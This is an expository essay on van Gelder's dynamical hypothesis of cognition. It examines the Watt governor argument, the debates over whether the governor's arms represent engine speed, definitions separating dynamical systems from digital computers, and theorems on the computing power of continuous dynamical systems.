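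If that is right, a task can seem to require calculation and still be done without it. Newell and Simon had counted the lack of a specific competitor as evidence for their hypothesis, but the governor suggests that people may have just failed to imagine one. Van Gelder proposed that cognitive systems might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine.

Van Gelder listed several other differences between the two governors. The computational one performs a cycle of separate operations and divides the work among specialised parts that send messages to one another, an arrangement he called homuncular, from the Latin for "little man". But as Wheeler points out, these differences follow from the first one, given how van Gelder defines his terms, because without representations there can be no messages between the parts and no calculation on their contents.

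One objection is that van Gelder chose an unnecessarily elaborate program. A simpler one could read the speed, use a fixed formula to set the valve, and repeat. Wheeler concedes that the original may be overcomplicated, but replies that even the simplest version would have one number for the speed and another for the valve. Anyone who wants to defend computationalism with this example has to show that Watt's device itself represents or computes something, not just that a computer could do the same job.

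### Does the angle of the arms represent the engine's speed?

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, although the angle is larger when the engine runs faster and is the obvious candidate for a representation. On his account, a representation stands in for some state of affairs under a general scheme, and so enables the system to behave appropriately towards that state of affairs. He argued that the angle is related to the speed in a different way, and that representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply" to that relation.

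One of van Gelder's reasons is that the angle matches the speed only at equilibrium. In the example above, just after the spindle speeds up, the arms are still at 47 degrees, the equilibrium angle for 6 radians per second, but the spindle is turning at 7. He adds that the governor's most important work happens out of equilibrium.

This reason conflates two kinds of equilibrium. The arms can be close to their resting angle for the current speed while the speed itself is still changing. Suppose r is 5 per second and the spindle is passing through 7 radians per second, gaining 0.1 every second. By the equation, the arms are then only about a tenth of a degree behind the angle they would have at a steady 7. A gradual change like this is closer to normal running than a sudden jump, because a heavy flywheel changes speed slowly. Weinberger also notes that treating the arms as adjusting instantly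 changes the analysis little. So the angle can match the speed well while the governor is correcting it, if the arms respond quickly compared with the engine.

Van Gelder's other reason is the coupling between the arms' angle and the engine's speed. Each continuously affects the other, because the angle depends on the speed and also controls it through the valve. He thought this relationship was too complex to describe by saying that one represents the other. But a speedometer needle also affects the speed it depends on, because the driver looks at it and presses or releases the accelerator, and the needle still represents the speed. If the needle and the arms differ in this respect, it is because a driver interprets the needle, whereas a metal linkage connects the arms to the valve.

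In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel argued that dynamicists were wrong to think they had done without internal stand-ins. On his analysis, the angle of the governor's arms carries information about the speed, and the governor uses that information, since the valve opens or closes according to the angle. He relied on Newell's 1980 definition of designation, a later version of the one in the physical symbol system hypothesis. X designates Y, relative to some process, if the process takes X as its input and, as a result, behaves in a way that depends on Y. The governor fits this definition, with the angle as X, the speed as Y, and the movement of the valve as the process.

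The angle of the governor's arms also meets a stricter requirement that philosophers often place on representations, that they be capable of being wrong. If the belt or gearing that drives the spindle fails while the engine is running fast, the arms drop and the valve opens wide, which would be the right response if the engine had stopped. The valve's movement depends directly on the arms, and on the engine's speed only while the arms follow it. Van Gelder could call this an ordinary breakdown rather than an error, but it shows that the angle stands in for the engine's speed in controlling the valve.

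In *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a blogger who rejects internal mental representations, and who had praised the governor argument for years, conceded that Bechtel might be right about the governor. The blogger also noted that the patterns of light and sound that reach our senses meet the definitions of representation, so some representations would be outside the organism. A commenter offered another example, the voltage in an intercom's wire, which varies with the speaker's voice and drives the loudspeaker at the other end. If a signal in a wire is enough for representation, finding representations in the brain tells us very little about how people think.

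Wheeler had already complained about this weakening of the term. He describes a plant that turns to face the sunrise about an hour before dawn, and that two of his colleagues insisted must represent the sun. In his view, they were treating any internal state as a representation. In a counterexample he borrows from the roboticist Randall Beer, the concentrations of chemicals in an industrial distillation column affect what the column does next, and so affect the company's performance, but they represent nothing about the company.

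The column is a good example of an internal state that isn't a representation. The plant is a less helpful example for Wheeler, because it adjusts to the sun before sunrise. Whatever process inside it keeps time with the sun overnight is more plausibly described as standing in for the sun than the governor's arms are as standing in for the engine's speed, because the engine is always present to push the arms.

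Anthony Chemero, a philosopher sympathetic to the dynamicists, asked what Bechtel's analysis adds. He argued that once we have equations that describe how the governor behaves, representationalists still have to explain why it matters that one of the variables is a representation. We can already predict the angle, the valve opening and the speed from the equations, and calling the angle a representation doesn't improve the predictions.

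One answer is that the term groups together devices with different equations. A modern engineer could replace the spindle and arms with an electrical speed sensor and a motor that moves the valve. The equation for the arms wouldn't apply to this device, but the device would still contain something that varies with the engine's speed and sets the valve accordingly. That shared arrangement explains why both devices work and why either would fail if its connection to the engine broke. Chemero could accept this but use the word "sensor" instead, and for a device this simple it is hard to say what would be lost.

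### A representation without a program

Even if Bechtel is right, it doesn't follow that the governor is a classical computer. He distinguishes a representation's role, which is to stand in for something, from its format. The angle of the arms may have that role, but its format differs from that of the strokes on a Turing machine's tape. The angle varies continuously, so there is no finite set of marks for an algorithm to tell apart, and the governor has no sequence of steps. Van Gelder could have given up his claim about representation and still concluded that the governor doesn't perform classical computation.

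Van Gelder would have had to give up a more general claim, however. He wrote that representation, computation, sequential and cyclic operation, and homuncularity "form a mutually interdependent cluster", and that a device with one of these properties will standardly have the others. If the governor's arms represent the engine's speed, the governor has representation without the rest. "Standardly" allows for exceptions, but van Gelder had offered the governor as a device that lacks the whole cluster.

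The last step of his argument, which infers that the governor doesn't compute because it has no representations, has a different weakness. The stroke-adding machine works the same way whether or not its strokes mean anything, and some philosophers define computation without mentioning representation. Some would also say that the governor performs analog computation, since it implements a mathematical function from engine speed to valve opening. Van Gelder didn't object to calling it a computer in that sense. Wheeler reports that he had never meant to deny that the device solves the problem of governing the engine. Wheeler adds that this notion of computation is far too weak to explain cognition, because so many physical systems implement functions.

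Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, objects, as Pronovost does, that what van Gelder calls the computational hypothesis is Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, which concerns one kind of computer. Connectionists reject symbols but still regard brains as computers, and the philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski call any physical device a computer if causal interactions among its states lead from one state to the next. Their definition is broad enough to include the governor, but also a stomach. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as computing. The governor shows that an engine can be regulated without symbols or a program, but most connectionists would never have thought otherwise.

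### What the governor regulates

Using a causal model that he and the philosopher Colin Allen had sketched in an earlier paper, Weinberger shows that the speed at which a governed engine settles depends on the load. Van Gelder, like most people who write about the governor, had wrongly described it as keeping the engine at a constant speed.

The figures for the 0.4-metre arms show why. Suppose the engine is driving a few looms, with the spindle at 7 radians per second and the arms at 60 degrees. Someone connects more looms, the engine slows, and the arms fall. If the valve lets in just enough steam for the heavier load when the arms are at 47 degrees, the engine settles with the spindle at 6 radians per second. It can't return to 7, because the arms would go back up to 60 degrees and the valve would admit only enough steam for the original looms. Since the same arms respond to the speed and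 set the valve, the governor can supply more steam only if the engine runs more slowly. Weinberger notes that in practice the effect on speed is fairly weak. He thinks the governor's other achievement, matching the steam supply to the load, is just as important.

The program that van Gelder imagined would do better, because it keeps adjusting the valve until the measured speed equals the desired one. If it settles at all, it settles at 7 however many looms there are. The two governors therefore don't do quite the same job. A closer match for Watt's device would be the simpler program, which sets the valve from the current speed by a fixed formula.

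Weinberger's analysis supports van Gelder on another point. Textbook equations for the governor often include a desired speed, but no part of the device corresponds to it. An engineer can adjust the governor so that the engine runs faster or slower, but the governor never performs the second step of the imagined program, comparing the actual speed with a target.

Holding a speed exactly takes a different kind of controller, one that responds to the sum of past deviations as well as the current one, as a car's cruise control does. According to Weinberger, engineers didn't achieve this until the 1920s, and such a controller does need some internal way of keeping track of its target. The running total of past deviations looks more like a representation than the angle of the governor's arms does, because those deviations are over. The total needn't be a symbol, though, since an engineer could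 store it as the charge on a capacitor. So a more capable regulator may need something more like memory, but not a program.

In the causal model over short periods, the speed affects the angle, the angle affects the steam, and the steam affects how fast the speed is changing. The present angle affects only the speed a moment later, not the present speed. Each step in the loop therefore runs in one direction, so the angle can be an effect of the speed and stand in for it even though the two are coupled.

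Over longer periods, however, the load determines how much steam the engine needs to run steadily, and the steam determines where the arms and the speed settle. The settled angle therefore varies with both the load and the speed, and a representationalist has to say which of them it represents. Bechtel would presumably say the speed, because the load affects the arms only by changing the speed. But the governor is useful to the factory because it matches steam to load, so someone who identifies what a state represents by what it is useful for could choose the load instead.

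### Anti-representationalism

Anti-representationalism is the view that we can and should explain cognition, or at least a large part of it, without internal representations. Wheeler held in 1993 that a thoroughgoing dynamicist bets against any theory that treats the crucial aspects of cognition as the processing of internal states that encode facts about the world. Researchers who built simple robots in the same period often agreed. They wanted machines that could get around in a changing environment, and found that continuous interaction with it could replace much of the internal modeling they had expected to need.

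Van Gelder denied thinking that the brain has no representations, though readers often attribute this view to him because of the governor. When the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a "Hard Line van Gelder" who held it, van Gelder replied that he had explicitly rejected that position in 1995. He said that most dynamical models of cognition include representations and that his hypothesis opposed digital computation.

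Eliasmith finds this hard to reconcile with the governor argument. He asks why the governor wouldn't count as representational if attractors and trajectories can be representations. The example gives his question some force, because the 60-degree position is an attractor when the spindle turns at 7 radians per second, and the attractor at 6 radians per second is different. Van Gelder can reply that an attractor is a representation only if it stands in for something. But he would still have to answer Bechtel's claim that the angle does stand in for the speed.

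If minds contain representations, dynamicists can't use the governor to argue, as van Gelder first suggested, that cognition is non-computational because it lacks them. They would have to argue from the format of the representations or from how the representations change. This position is more modest, but it fits the models van Gelder admired, such as decision field theory, in which continuous quantities represent the chooser's preferences.

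### Is a governor a good model for a mind?

Van Gelder didn't think governors were cognitive, or that a mind was just a more complicated governor. Eliasmith therefore asks what the comparison is meant to show, and considers three roles the governor might play.

The governor can't do for dynamicism what the Turing machine does for the classical theory, because it is a particular physical device and nothing about it determines which other systems are relevantly similar. A Turing machine is a mathematical object with an exact definition, and mathematicians have proved which other formal systems are equivalent to it. There is also no biological reason to treat the governor as a basic unit, like the artificial neuron in connectionism, and van Gelder himself rejected that idea. That leaves it as an illustration of two ideas, that very different systems can do the same task and that cognition might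 be dynamical instead of symbolic. Eliasmith thinks both were already familiar from connectionism.

Wheeler gives a better reason for taking the comparison seriously. Governing an engine and acting in the world both involve continuous adjustment to changing surroundings. He argues that if the usual style of explanation fails for something as simple as a governor, it is bound to fail for people, who interact with their surroundings in far more complex ways. The similarity is real for activities such as catching a ball or walking over rough ground. But the conclusion doesn't follow for cognition in general, because the additional complexity may be what makes representations necessary. A person working out the seven moves of the Tower of Hanoi has to take account of positions that don't exist yet, whereas the engine that moves the governor's arms is always present. Wheeler himself reports Beer's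 view that a computational theory may turn out to be right for deliberate reasoning.

Van Gelder's cognitive example was a model by Townsend and Busemeyer, closely related to decision field theory, in which motivation, preference and distance from a desired object change together. He described it as a model of decision-making, which he considered as clear a case of a high-level cognitive task as any. Eliasmith points out that the model is applied to the recurring decision to eat, and that Busemeyer and Townsend describe their work as a theory of computations that neurons carry out. That description shows how they use the word "computation", but not whether the process is classical. The point about eating is harder to answer, because van Gelder needed a clear case of human thought and any hungry animal faces the same decision.

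The governor shows that a task need not involve symbolic calculation just because a programmer would solve it that way. It doesn't show which human abilities are like governing an engine. To claim that minds are like the governor and unlike a Turing machine, a dynamicist also needs a definition of "dynamical system" that includes one and excludes the other.

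## Are digital computers dynamical systems too?

Some mathematicians call anything that changes over time a dynamical system, which would include Turing machines. An older definition covers only bodies moved by forces, which would exclude Turing machines but also people's preferences. Van Gelder collected seven definitions, from the narrowest to the broadest, and found that cognitive scientists hadn't settled on any of them. In 1998 he proposed his own as part of a full statement of the dynamical hypothesis.

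### The hypothesis

Van Gelder divided his slogan, "cognitive agents are dynamical systems", into two claims. The nature hypothesis is that for every kind of cognitive performance by a person or other animal, the agent instantiates a quantitative system "at the highest relevant level of causal organization", and performances of that kind are the behaviour of that system. The knowledge hypothesis is that we can and should understand this causal organisation by building dynamical models and using the mathematics of dynamical systems.

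He said "instantiates" because a system, in his sense, is a set of variables that depend on one another, and a person isn't a set of variables. A person has properties that vary, and different groups of these properties form different systems. When someone chooses between two jobs, the relevant variables may be preferences. When the same person wags two fingers in rhythm, the relevant variable may be the timing of one finger relative to the other. A model of each system could be right, since one agent can instantiate many systems at once.

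Van Gelder's claim concerns the highest relevant level, the level at which we explain a performance as a cognitive one. In his examples, the variables at that level are preferences, not the firing rates of cells. Classical theorists can therefore agree that neurons are dynamical systems without accepting his claim.

Van Gelder limited the dynamical hypothesis to evolved agents, and the philosopher Ronald Chrisley objected that it therefore couldn't tell us what cognition is. If a digital computer might also think, being dynamical isn't necessary for thinking, and it isn't sufficient either, since the solar system is dynamical but doesn't think. Van Gelder accepted this. He replied that cell doctrine, which says living things consist of cells, doesn't define life either, but still tells us something true about life on Earth. Newell and Simon had also compared their hypothesis to cell doctrine,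 but theirs was bolder, because it included the claim that anything with general intelligence must be a physical symbol system. Evidence that people are dynamical systems would refute that claim only if a dynamical system can't also be a physical symbol system, which depends on how the two terms are defined.

### Symbols and distances

Van Gelder took his definition of a digital computer largely from the philosopher John Haugeland. It has four requirements, all of which the stroke-adding machine meets:

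1. Each variable takes one of a set of discrete values, and takes it reliably. A cell of the tape is either blank or holds a stroke.
2. Time is a series of separate moments in a fixed order. The machine has a first step, a second step and so on, and nothing happens between them.
3. An algorithm specifies each change of state using only those discrete values. In a physical machine, the changes must also happen because the states have those values.
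4. The states and behaviour make sense under a systematic interpretation. Here rows of strokes stand for numbers, and the machine adds one.

A dynamical system, by contrast, is a quantitative system, in which distances between states, or in time, affect behaviour. Van Gelder defined distance precisely using a metric, a mathematical rule that assigns a number to every pair of states. The number is zero only when the two states are the same, it doesn't depend on which state comes first, and going through a third state never makes the total distance shorter.

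In the weakest sense, a system is quantitative if its behaviour depends systematically on distances between its states. One example is a model that halves a quantity at every step without specifying how long a step lasts. In a more deeply quantitative system, the amount of change also depends on how much time has passed, so the system has rates of change. In the choice equation, for example, the leaning grows at a rate of 0.375 at x = 0.5 and about 0.377 at the nearby state x = 0.51. In some systems, the rates of change themselves affect how things change. The acceleration of the arms of Watt's governor, for example, depends partly on how fast they are already swinging.

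This definition doesn't require continuity. Van Gelder counted some models that advance in steps as dynamical, though several of his critics thought he was contrasting continuous systems with discrete ones. He thought that distance plays no role in a typical Turing machine. The machine's next move depends on whether a cell contains a stroke, not on how far a stroke is from a blank. The instruction table also doesn't refer to how far the scanner has travelled, even though the cells lie at distances from one another along the tape. Van Gelder thought distance in time was irrelevant too, and remarked that we could replace the numbers of the steps with names from the New York telephone directory.

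### Is the hypothesis trivially true?

If everything is a dynamical system, then saying that people are dynamical systems is uninformative. Van Gelder called this objection "mostly bluff". He agreed that every person trivially instantiates some dynamical system, but denied that every kind of cognitive performance is trivially dynamical at the highest relevant level. In his view, an ordinary computer's performances are not dynamical at that level, and classical theorists think the same of people's. He added that if the knowledge hypothesis were trivially true, cognitive science would have been finished long ago, whereas researchers can spend a career trying to explain one ability in dynamical terms.

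The psychologists Nick Braisby, Richard Cooper and Bradley Franks replied that van Gelder had left the highest relevant level to intuition, which made the hypothesis impossible to test. Gregory Mulhauser, a researcher at British Telecom, thought looking for such a level was like looking for the highest relevant integer in number theory. Van Gelder answered that the level varies with the kind of performance, as it does elsewhere in science. For example, we explain the movement of continents in terms of tectonic plates, and photosynthesis in terms of molecules.

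But this leaves open what counts as one kind of performance. David Noelle, a cognitive scientist, used the example of following instructions. When people learn a sorting task from both a rule and examples, similarities between the examples sometimes interfere with applying the rule. Noelle and a colleague had built a connectionist network that showed this interference. A classical theorist could reply that simply following the rule, considered over a few seconds, is a separate performance that a symbolic program explains best. A dynamicist could define the performance broadly enough to include the interference. If each side can define the performance to suit its own theory, no evidence will decide between them.

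Van Gelder trusted scientists' judgement to settle where the boundaries fall. He said the hypothesis would prove false if, after long investigation, scientists had abandoned dynamical models for some other kind. He compared it to the hypothesis that natural selection explains all biological complexity, which makes specific predictions only when combined with many other assumptions. This standard is reasonable for such a general claim, but it means that no single experiment can refute the hypothesis. If mental arithmetic turned out to be literal symbol manipulation in the head, he would accept it as an exception and still consider the hypothesis true in general.

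### What a Macintosh is

A more specific objection is that computers are made of electrical circuits, which are dynamical systems. If a dynamical system can be a digital computer, showing that people are dynamical systems doesn't show that they aren't digital computers.

Van Gelder answered by distinguishing three relations that "are" can express: instantiation, implementation and identity. In his example, the Macintosh that calculates his taxes instantiates both an enormous electrical system, whose variables are voltages and currents, and a digital computer, whose variables include the contents of memory. The electrical system implements the digital one, meaning that the digital system's variables are built up out of the electrical system's. (Chalmers uses "implement" for a relation between a physical system and an abstract computation, which van Gelder calls realisation.) But the two systems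 aren't identical, because identical systems would have exactly the same variables. The Macintosh also isn't identical with either system, since it is an object and not a set of variables.

A single memory cell shows the difference. Suppose its voltage obeys the choice equation, and the computer treats any value above zero as a 1 and any value below zero as a 0. Voltages of 0.9 and 1.1 are different states of the electrical system, and the first rises towards a voltage of 1 while the second falls towards it. The digital system is in the same state in both cases, and that state stays the same as the voltage changes.

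Steven Quartz, a computational neuroscientist, found this confusing and insisted that the Macintosh either is a dynamical system or isn't. He preferred to ask which level of explanation we need. We can ignore the voltages when explaining how the machine calculates taxes, but we may need them to explain why it crashes. Van Gelder's distinctions are compatible with that advice and give a reason for it, because the digital variables leave out the facts about voltage that might explain the crash.

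This answer limits dynamicists as well as their critics. If a computer's electrical dynamics don't make tax calculation a dynamical performance, then neural dynamics don't make human thinking one either. Evidence about neurons supports the 1998 hypothesis only when it is also evidence about cognitive-level variables.

### Counting steps as distance

The psychologists Nick Chater and Ulrike Hahn accepted van Gelder's definition and argued that Turing machines satisfy it. They defined the distance between two states of a machine as the smallest number of steps between them. Given four strokes, for example, the stroke-adding machine starts five steps from its final state. Each step takes the machine to a state exactly one unit away, so its behaviour is systematically related to both distance and time.

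Van Gelder complained that they hadn't proved that their measure is a metric. The gap is real, because a distance has to be the same in both directions and the machine never runs backwards. But counting steps along any chain of states, whether forwards or backwards, makes the distance symmetric. Some pairs of states have no chain between them, such as a state from the run on four strokes and one from the run on five. Those pairs would be infinitely far apart, which the standard definition of a metric doesn't allow, but mathematicians have routine ways of handling this.

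Van Gelder's better reply was that Chater and Hahn's distances come from the behaviour they are supposed to help describe. We can't say how far apart two states are without first working out what the machine does. With the choice equation, we know that values of x of 0.5 and 0.6 are 0.1 apart before we know how x changes, so the equation adds information. He conceded that his definition had been too broad and amended it to require a metric that we can specify independently of the system's behaviour.

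This rules out Chater and Hahn's example. On their measure, a machine that adds strokes and a machine that plays chess both move at one unit per step, so the measure gives no information about either. But the amended definition still doesn't exclude all digital computers. In the program that simulates the choice equation in steps of 0.1, the distance between successive values of x is the ordinary difference between two numbers, which we know before running the program. How much x changes at each step depends on how far it is from 0, 1 and −1. If the program stores x to eight digits, it also meets the four requirements for a digital computer, as Garson pointed out, so it appears to satisfy both of van Gelder's definitions.

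He had allowed for some overlap. He wrote that an orange can be both a Valencia and expensive, and that one set of variables can be both digital and quantitative in "coincidental, contrived, or trivial cases". But programs that calculate with numbers are both digital and quantitative, and they are too common to count as such cases.

Van Gelder could reply that the rule has to capture what causes the changes, and that a processor responds to patterns of digits, not to amounts. In four-digit binary code, 7 (0111) and 8 (1000) differ in every digit, while 0 (0000) and 8 differ in only one. A description of the machine in terms of its digits therefore leaves out the distances between numbers. But van Gelder also told us to look at the highest relevant level, and for a program that tracks a changing quantity, that seems to be the level of the numbers. Mulhauser described a similar case, a Macintosh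 that shows balls bouncing across its screen. The equations of elastic collisions may predict the balls' paths better than a description of the software does, although there are no balls inside the machine.

The amendment also causes trouble for psychological models. Eliasmith pointed out in 1998 that we can measure a planet's speed but have no idea how to measure "valence", a quantity in decision field theory, in a real person. If researchers can estimate a person's leaning only from the person's choices and response times, the scale comes from behaviour, and the metric isn't clearly independent. Recordings from the neurons behind a choice could supply an independent scale. Without something like that, a dynamicist has to assume that distances in the model correspond to real distances in the person.

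So the two definitions describe different properties, as van Gelder intended, but one system can have both. Even if a human ability depends on distances between states, it could still be digital computation.

### Computers as a kind of dynamical system

Wheeler, who had defended the governor argument, thought van Gelder's definition was too narrow. He proposed counting any state-determined system as dynamical, meaning one whose current state always determines what it does next. Its variables could be quantities or symbols, so digital computers would be one kind of dynamical system and quantitative systems another. All cognition would then be dynamical, but to different degrees. He expected explanations to become more quantitative as an activity involved the body and its surroundings more closely, with mental arithmetic near one end of the range and playing football near the other.

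Van Gelder objected that many good dynamical models, including decision field theory, contain random noise, so their current state doesn't determine their future. Wheeler could say instead that the current state determines the probabilities of what comes next. But then almost any system would count as dynamical, and calling people dynamical systems would give us very little information.

The broad definition has an exact mathematical form, which Giunti (1996), in *Beyond Computationalism*, sets out. A deterministic dynamical system consists of a set of times T, a set of states M, and a function gᵗ for each time t, which takes any state to the state the system will be in after t has passed. The functions must obey two rules:

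g⁰(x) = x
gᵗ(gˢ(x)) = gᵗ⁺ˢ(x)

The first rule is that running the system for zero time leaves its state unchanged. The second is that running it for s and then for t gives the same result as running it for s + t. In the choice equation with even evidence, T is the real numbers from zero upwards, M is a line, and g³ takes a leaning of 0.1 to about 0.90. Applying g¹·⁵ twice gives the same result, taking 0.1 to about 0.41 and then 0.41 to about 0.90. The stroke-adding machine also satisfies both rules. Its times are the whole numbers from zero upwards, and its states are all the combinations of tape contents, scanner position and internal state. Running it for two steps and then three leaves it in the same state as running it for five.

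Giunti calls a system with discrete time a cascade, and defines a computational system as a cascade that has an effective description. A cascade has one if we can pair its states one to one with finite strings of symbols so that a Turing machine can decide which strings represent states and another can compute each of the functions gᵗ. A system therefore isn't computational if its time is continuous, or if it has too many states to fit in even an infinite list, as it does when one of its variables can take every value on a line.

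All four of the systems in the table below are dynamical by the broad definition. They differ in other ways:

| System | Quantitative, as van Gelder requires? | Digital computer, by van Gelder's four requirements? | Cascade with an effective description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke-adding machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Choice equation | Yes | No | No |
| Choice equation in steps of 0.1, with exact values | Yes | No | No |
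| The same, with x stored to eight digits | Apparently | Yes | Yes |

Giunti concludes that anyone who explains cognition with continuous models can't also hold that cognition is essentially computation in the standard sense. Simulating the model digitally wouldn't avoid this conclusion, because the simulating machine would be doing the computing, not the cognitive system. This result is stronger than van Gelder's because Giunti's two classes can't overlap. But it depends on exactness that no experiment could detect. The last two rows of the table differ only in what happens after the eighth digit, and no measurement of a person's leaning will ever be that precise. So although the definition sorts models cleanly, we can't use it to determine which of two nearly identical models is true of a person.

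In his notes *Dynamics in Cognitive Science* (2004, last revised 2026), Shalizi agrees with Giunti that all computational systems are dynamical systems, but calls Giunti's view of computation "ridiculously restrictive". He complains that it makes even y = sin(x) an uncomputable function. This is because most real numbers can't be written with finitely many digits, so a Turing machine can't read or output them in full. Theorists since Turing have instead asked whether a machine can approximate the answer as closely as we like, and by that standard the sine function is computable. Giunti had already said that people could keep computationalism as a general hypothesis if they adopted a non-standard notion of computation. He also acknowledged that his premise about what can perform a standard computation was true by definition.

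Shalizi gives a further reason for calling a categorical opposition between dynamics and computation "deeply misguided". If we divide the states of a continuous system into a few regions and label each region with a symbol, the system produces a sequence of symbols as its state changes, and such sequences can follow the kinds of rules that computer scientists study. When Beer made a similar point in 1998, van Gelder replied that it showed only that we can map one kind of description onto another, as we do when we simulate the solar system. But these symbols are coarse-grained states of the system itself, whereas a simulation takes place in a different object. By van Gelder's own account of implementation, a continuous system could implement a symbolic one in this way, just as the voltages in his Macintosh implement its memory. Whether the brain does so is an empirical question.

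### Is there a fact to discover?

Beer, who was sympathetic to the dynamical approach, thought no definition could separate dynamical systems from digital computers as van Gelder wanted. Digital computers operate on integers, which are quantities. Cellular automata, grids of cells that change in steps according to fixed rules, are dynamical systems with discrete states. Chaotic systems can jump around their state spaces as erratically as a Turing machine, so he asked how anyone could tell from the jumps which kind of system was producing them. He concluded that because both kinds of mathematics cover so much, there is no fact for experiments to discover about whether an agent is computational or dynamical. He said the real disagreement among researchers is over which approach gives the most insight.

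Van Gelder answered the individual examples. The variables of a Turing machine that calculates with integers are the contents of its cells and the position and state of its scanner, so its states aren't integers. He also argued that two kinds of system can be different even if we can't tell them apart, just as a forged banknote that looks exactly like a real one is still a forgery because it didn't come from the mint.

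The banknote comparison works because we know independently what makes a note genuine, and Beer complained that we have no such standard for systems. He was right at least that the two categories are so broad that belonging to one doesn't settle whether a system belongs to the other. But there are still facts about how an agent works, such as whether a person stores subgoals while solving the Tower of Hanoi, or whether a preference builds up gradually before a choice. Researchers can investigate these without first deciding which category the person belongs to.

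### An old idea or a new one?

Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas said that if "the dynamical hypothesis" were replaced with "connectionism" throughout van Gelder's article, and related terms were changed similarly, the result could have appeared in about 1990. They said connectionists had by then won the argument against symbolic artificial intelligence and already knew the importance of networks whose activity feeds back on itself and changes over time.

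Van Gelder replied that he had never presented the approach as new, and had cited many connectionist models as examples of it. But the dynamical and connectionist approaches aren't the same. In his view, decision field theory isn't a connectionist model, and someone who models cognition with a network that passes signals once from input to output isn't thinking dynamically. He did say that philosophers' recognition of a distinctively dynamical approach was new.

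The philosopher Gerard O'Brien made a related criticism. He distinguished whether cognition involves computing with representations from whether the brain's mechanisms are digital. Connectionists typically answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Van Gelder's hypothesis concerns only the second, so it groups connectionists who believe in neural computation with researchers who reject computation altogether. Van Gelder accepted that his classification cut across O'Brien's. He had also written that dynamicists could "embrace the idea that cognitive processes are computational", as long as the computation wasn't digital. Eliasmith noticed that this was a change from 1995, when van Gelder had described cognition as the behaviour of a non-computational system. The 1998 version of the dynamical hypothesis opposes only classical computationalism.

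### Three decades later

Between 2023 and 2025 the journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published a collection called "The Dynamical Hypothesis Three Decades Later", edited by Luis Favela and Vicente Raja. Its subjects range from language use, in Gregoromichelaki and Mills's *Process and Dynamics in AI and Language Use* (2025), to how people coordinate with one another. Paxton, in *The Dynamical Hypothesis in Situ*, credits van Gelder's hypothesis with helping to change how researchers think about perception, action and cognition as they unfold over time. This credits the hypothesis with being useful as a framework, and a framework can be useful without being sharply defined.

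In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer now argues that the concept of a dynamical system, taken purely as mathematics, is "too weak" to be a scientific theory, and that researchers use dynamics in too many different ways for one hypothesis to cover them all. Chater and Hahn made a similar point in 1998. They wrote that if "dynamical" only meant "continuous", the hypothesis would be about as informative as the claim that the mind is discrete would have been before Turing and others developed a theory of symbolic computation. Beer proposes to add the missing content from sources including ecological psychology, neuroscience and research on how thinking depends on the body and its situation.

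Another critic argued in 2023 that the hypothesis applies to every system, so it can't distinguish cognitive systems from other systems or one theory of cognition from another. The critic proposed sorting dynamical systems along four dimensions: total-state or partial-state, internal or external, macroscopic or microscopic, and systemic or componential. Van Gelder had already made or left open some of these choices. He expected macroscopic variables such as preferences, and he allowed a system to include parts of the environment as well as the agent. A theorist who takes a position on all four dimensions says much more than that people are dynamical systems, and gives opponents more to test.

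The debate has also shifted to the level of neural systems. In *The dynamical renaissance in neuroscience*, Favela (2020) argues that the dynamical hypothesis is enjoying a revival among neuroscientists, especially those who study the control of movement. He thinks their success supports the claim that neural systems are dynamical systems, and that we can understand them as such without appealing to representations. A critic would ask whether these systems might also compute. The circuits in van Gelder's Macintosh are dynamical systems too, and we can explain how they work without mentioning taxes, but the machine still calculates taxes.

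## How much can dynamical systems compute?

Van Gelder expected critics to say that dynamics and computation can't be opposed, because dynamical systems can compute. By then, mathematicians had spent most of a decade proving theorems about how much these systems can compute. Such a theorem needs one convention for encoding an input in the system and another for reading its output.

A system that finds square roots shows what these conventions do. Let a be a positive number, and let x start at 1 and change according to

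dx/dt = a − x²

The input is the value of a, and the output is the value at which x settles. If a = 2, x rises when it is below √2 and falls when it is above, so √2 is an attractor. After one unit of time x is about 1.386, after two it is about 1.4125, and after three it is within about 0.0001 of √2. Each further unit of time divides the error by about 17.

The conventions need limits, because someone who worked out √2 in advance and started x there would have done the computing for the system. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), a dynamical system matches a Turing machine only under a decoding function, which translates the system's states into the machine's logical variables. In *The computational capacity of the Logistic family* (2026), Rojas and Yampolsky require a translation that a computer can carry out quickly. They fix it before choosing the particular system,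 so that nobody can hide the answer in the encoding. Whether a system computes when nobody has chosen an encoding for it is a separate question.

### Shannon's analog computer

In 1931 Vannevar Bush's group at MIT built the Differential Analyser, a mechanical machine for solving differential equations. Claude Shannon, one of its operators, published an idealised version in 1941, the General Purpose Analog Computer. It has four kinds of unit, connected by wires. One supplies a constant, one adds, one multiplies, and one integrates, accumulating a changing quantity over time. The wires can form loops. For the square-root equation, for example, a multiplier forms x², other units subtract it from a, and an integrator turns the result into x, which goes back to the multiplier.

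Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) explain in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* that these circuits generate the solutions of differential equations whose right-hand sides are polynomials. The choice equation, with its polynomial h + x − x³, is one such equation. The equation for the governor's arms is another, once we treat its sine and cosine as two extra variables.

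Shannon read the output in real time, so the machine's output at time t was the function's value at t. Under that convention, the machine can't produce some functions that a Turing machine can approximate to any accuracy, such as the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Later theorists let the input set the starting state and read the answer as the system converged on it, as in the square-root example. With this change, the two kinds of machine compute the same functions of real numbers.

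That left the question of speed. Elapsed time is a poor measure of it, because a continuous system can be altered to run through the same computation faster. Suppose we multiply the rate of change of every variable by a new variable u, which starts at 1 and obeys du/dt = u. The original variables follow the same path, but they now cover 1,000 units of the old time in about 7 units of the new. Bournez and colleagues therefore measure a computation by the length of the curve that the system traces through its state space. The change in u adds to that length, and u climbs from 1 to about 1,000 during those 7 units, so the speed-up does not make the computation any shorter by this measure.

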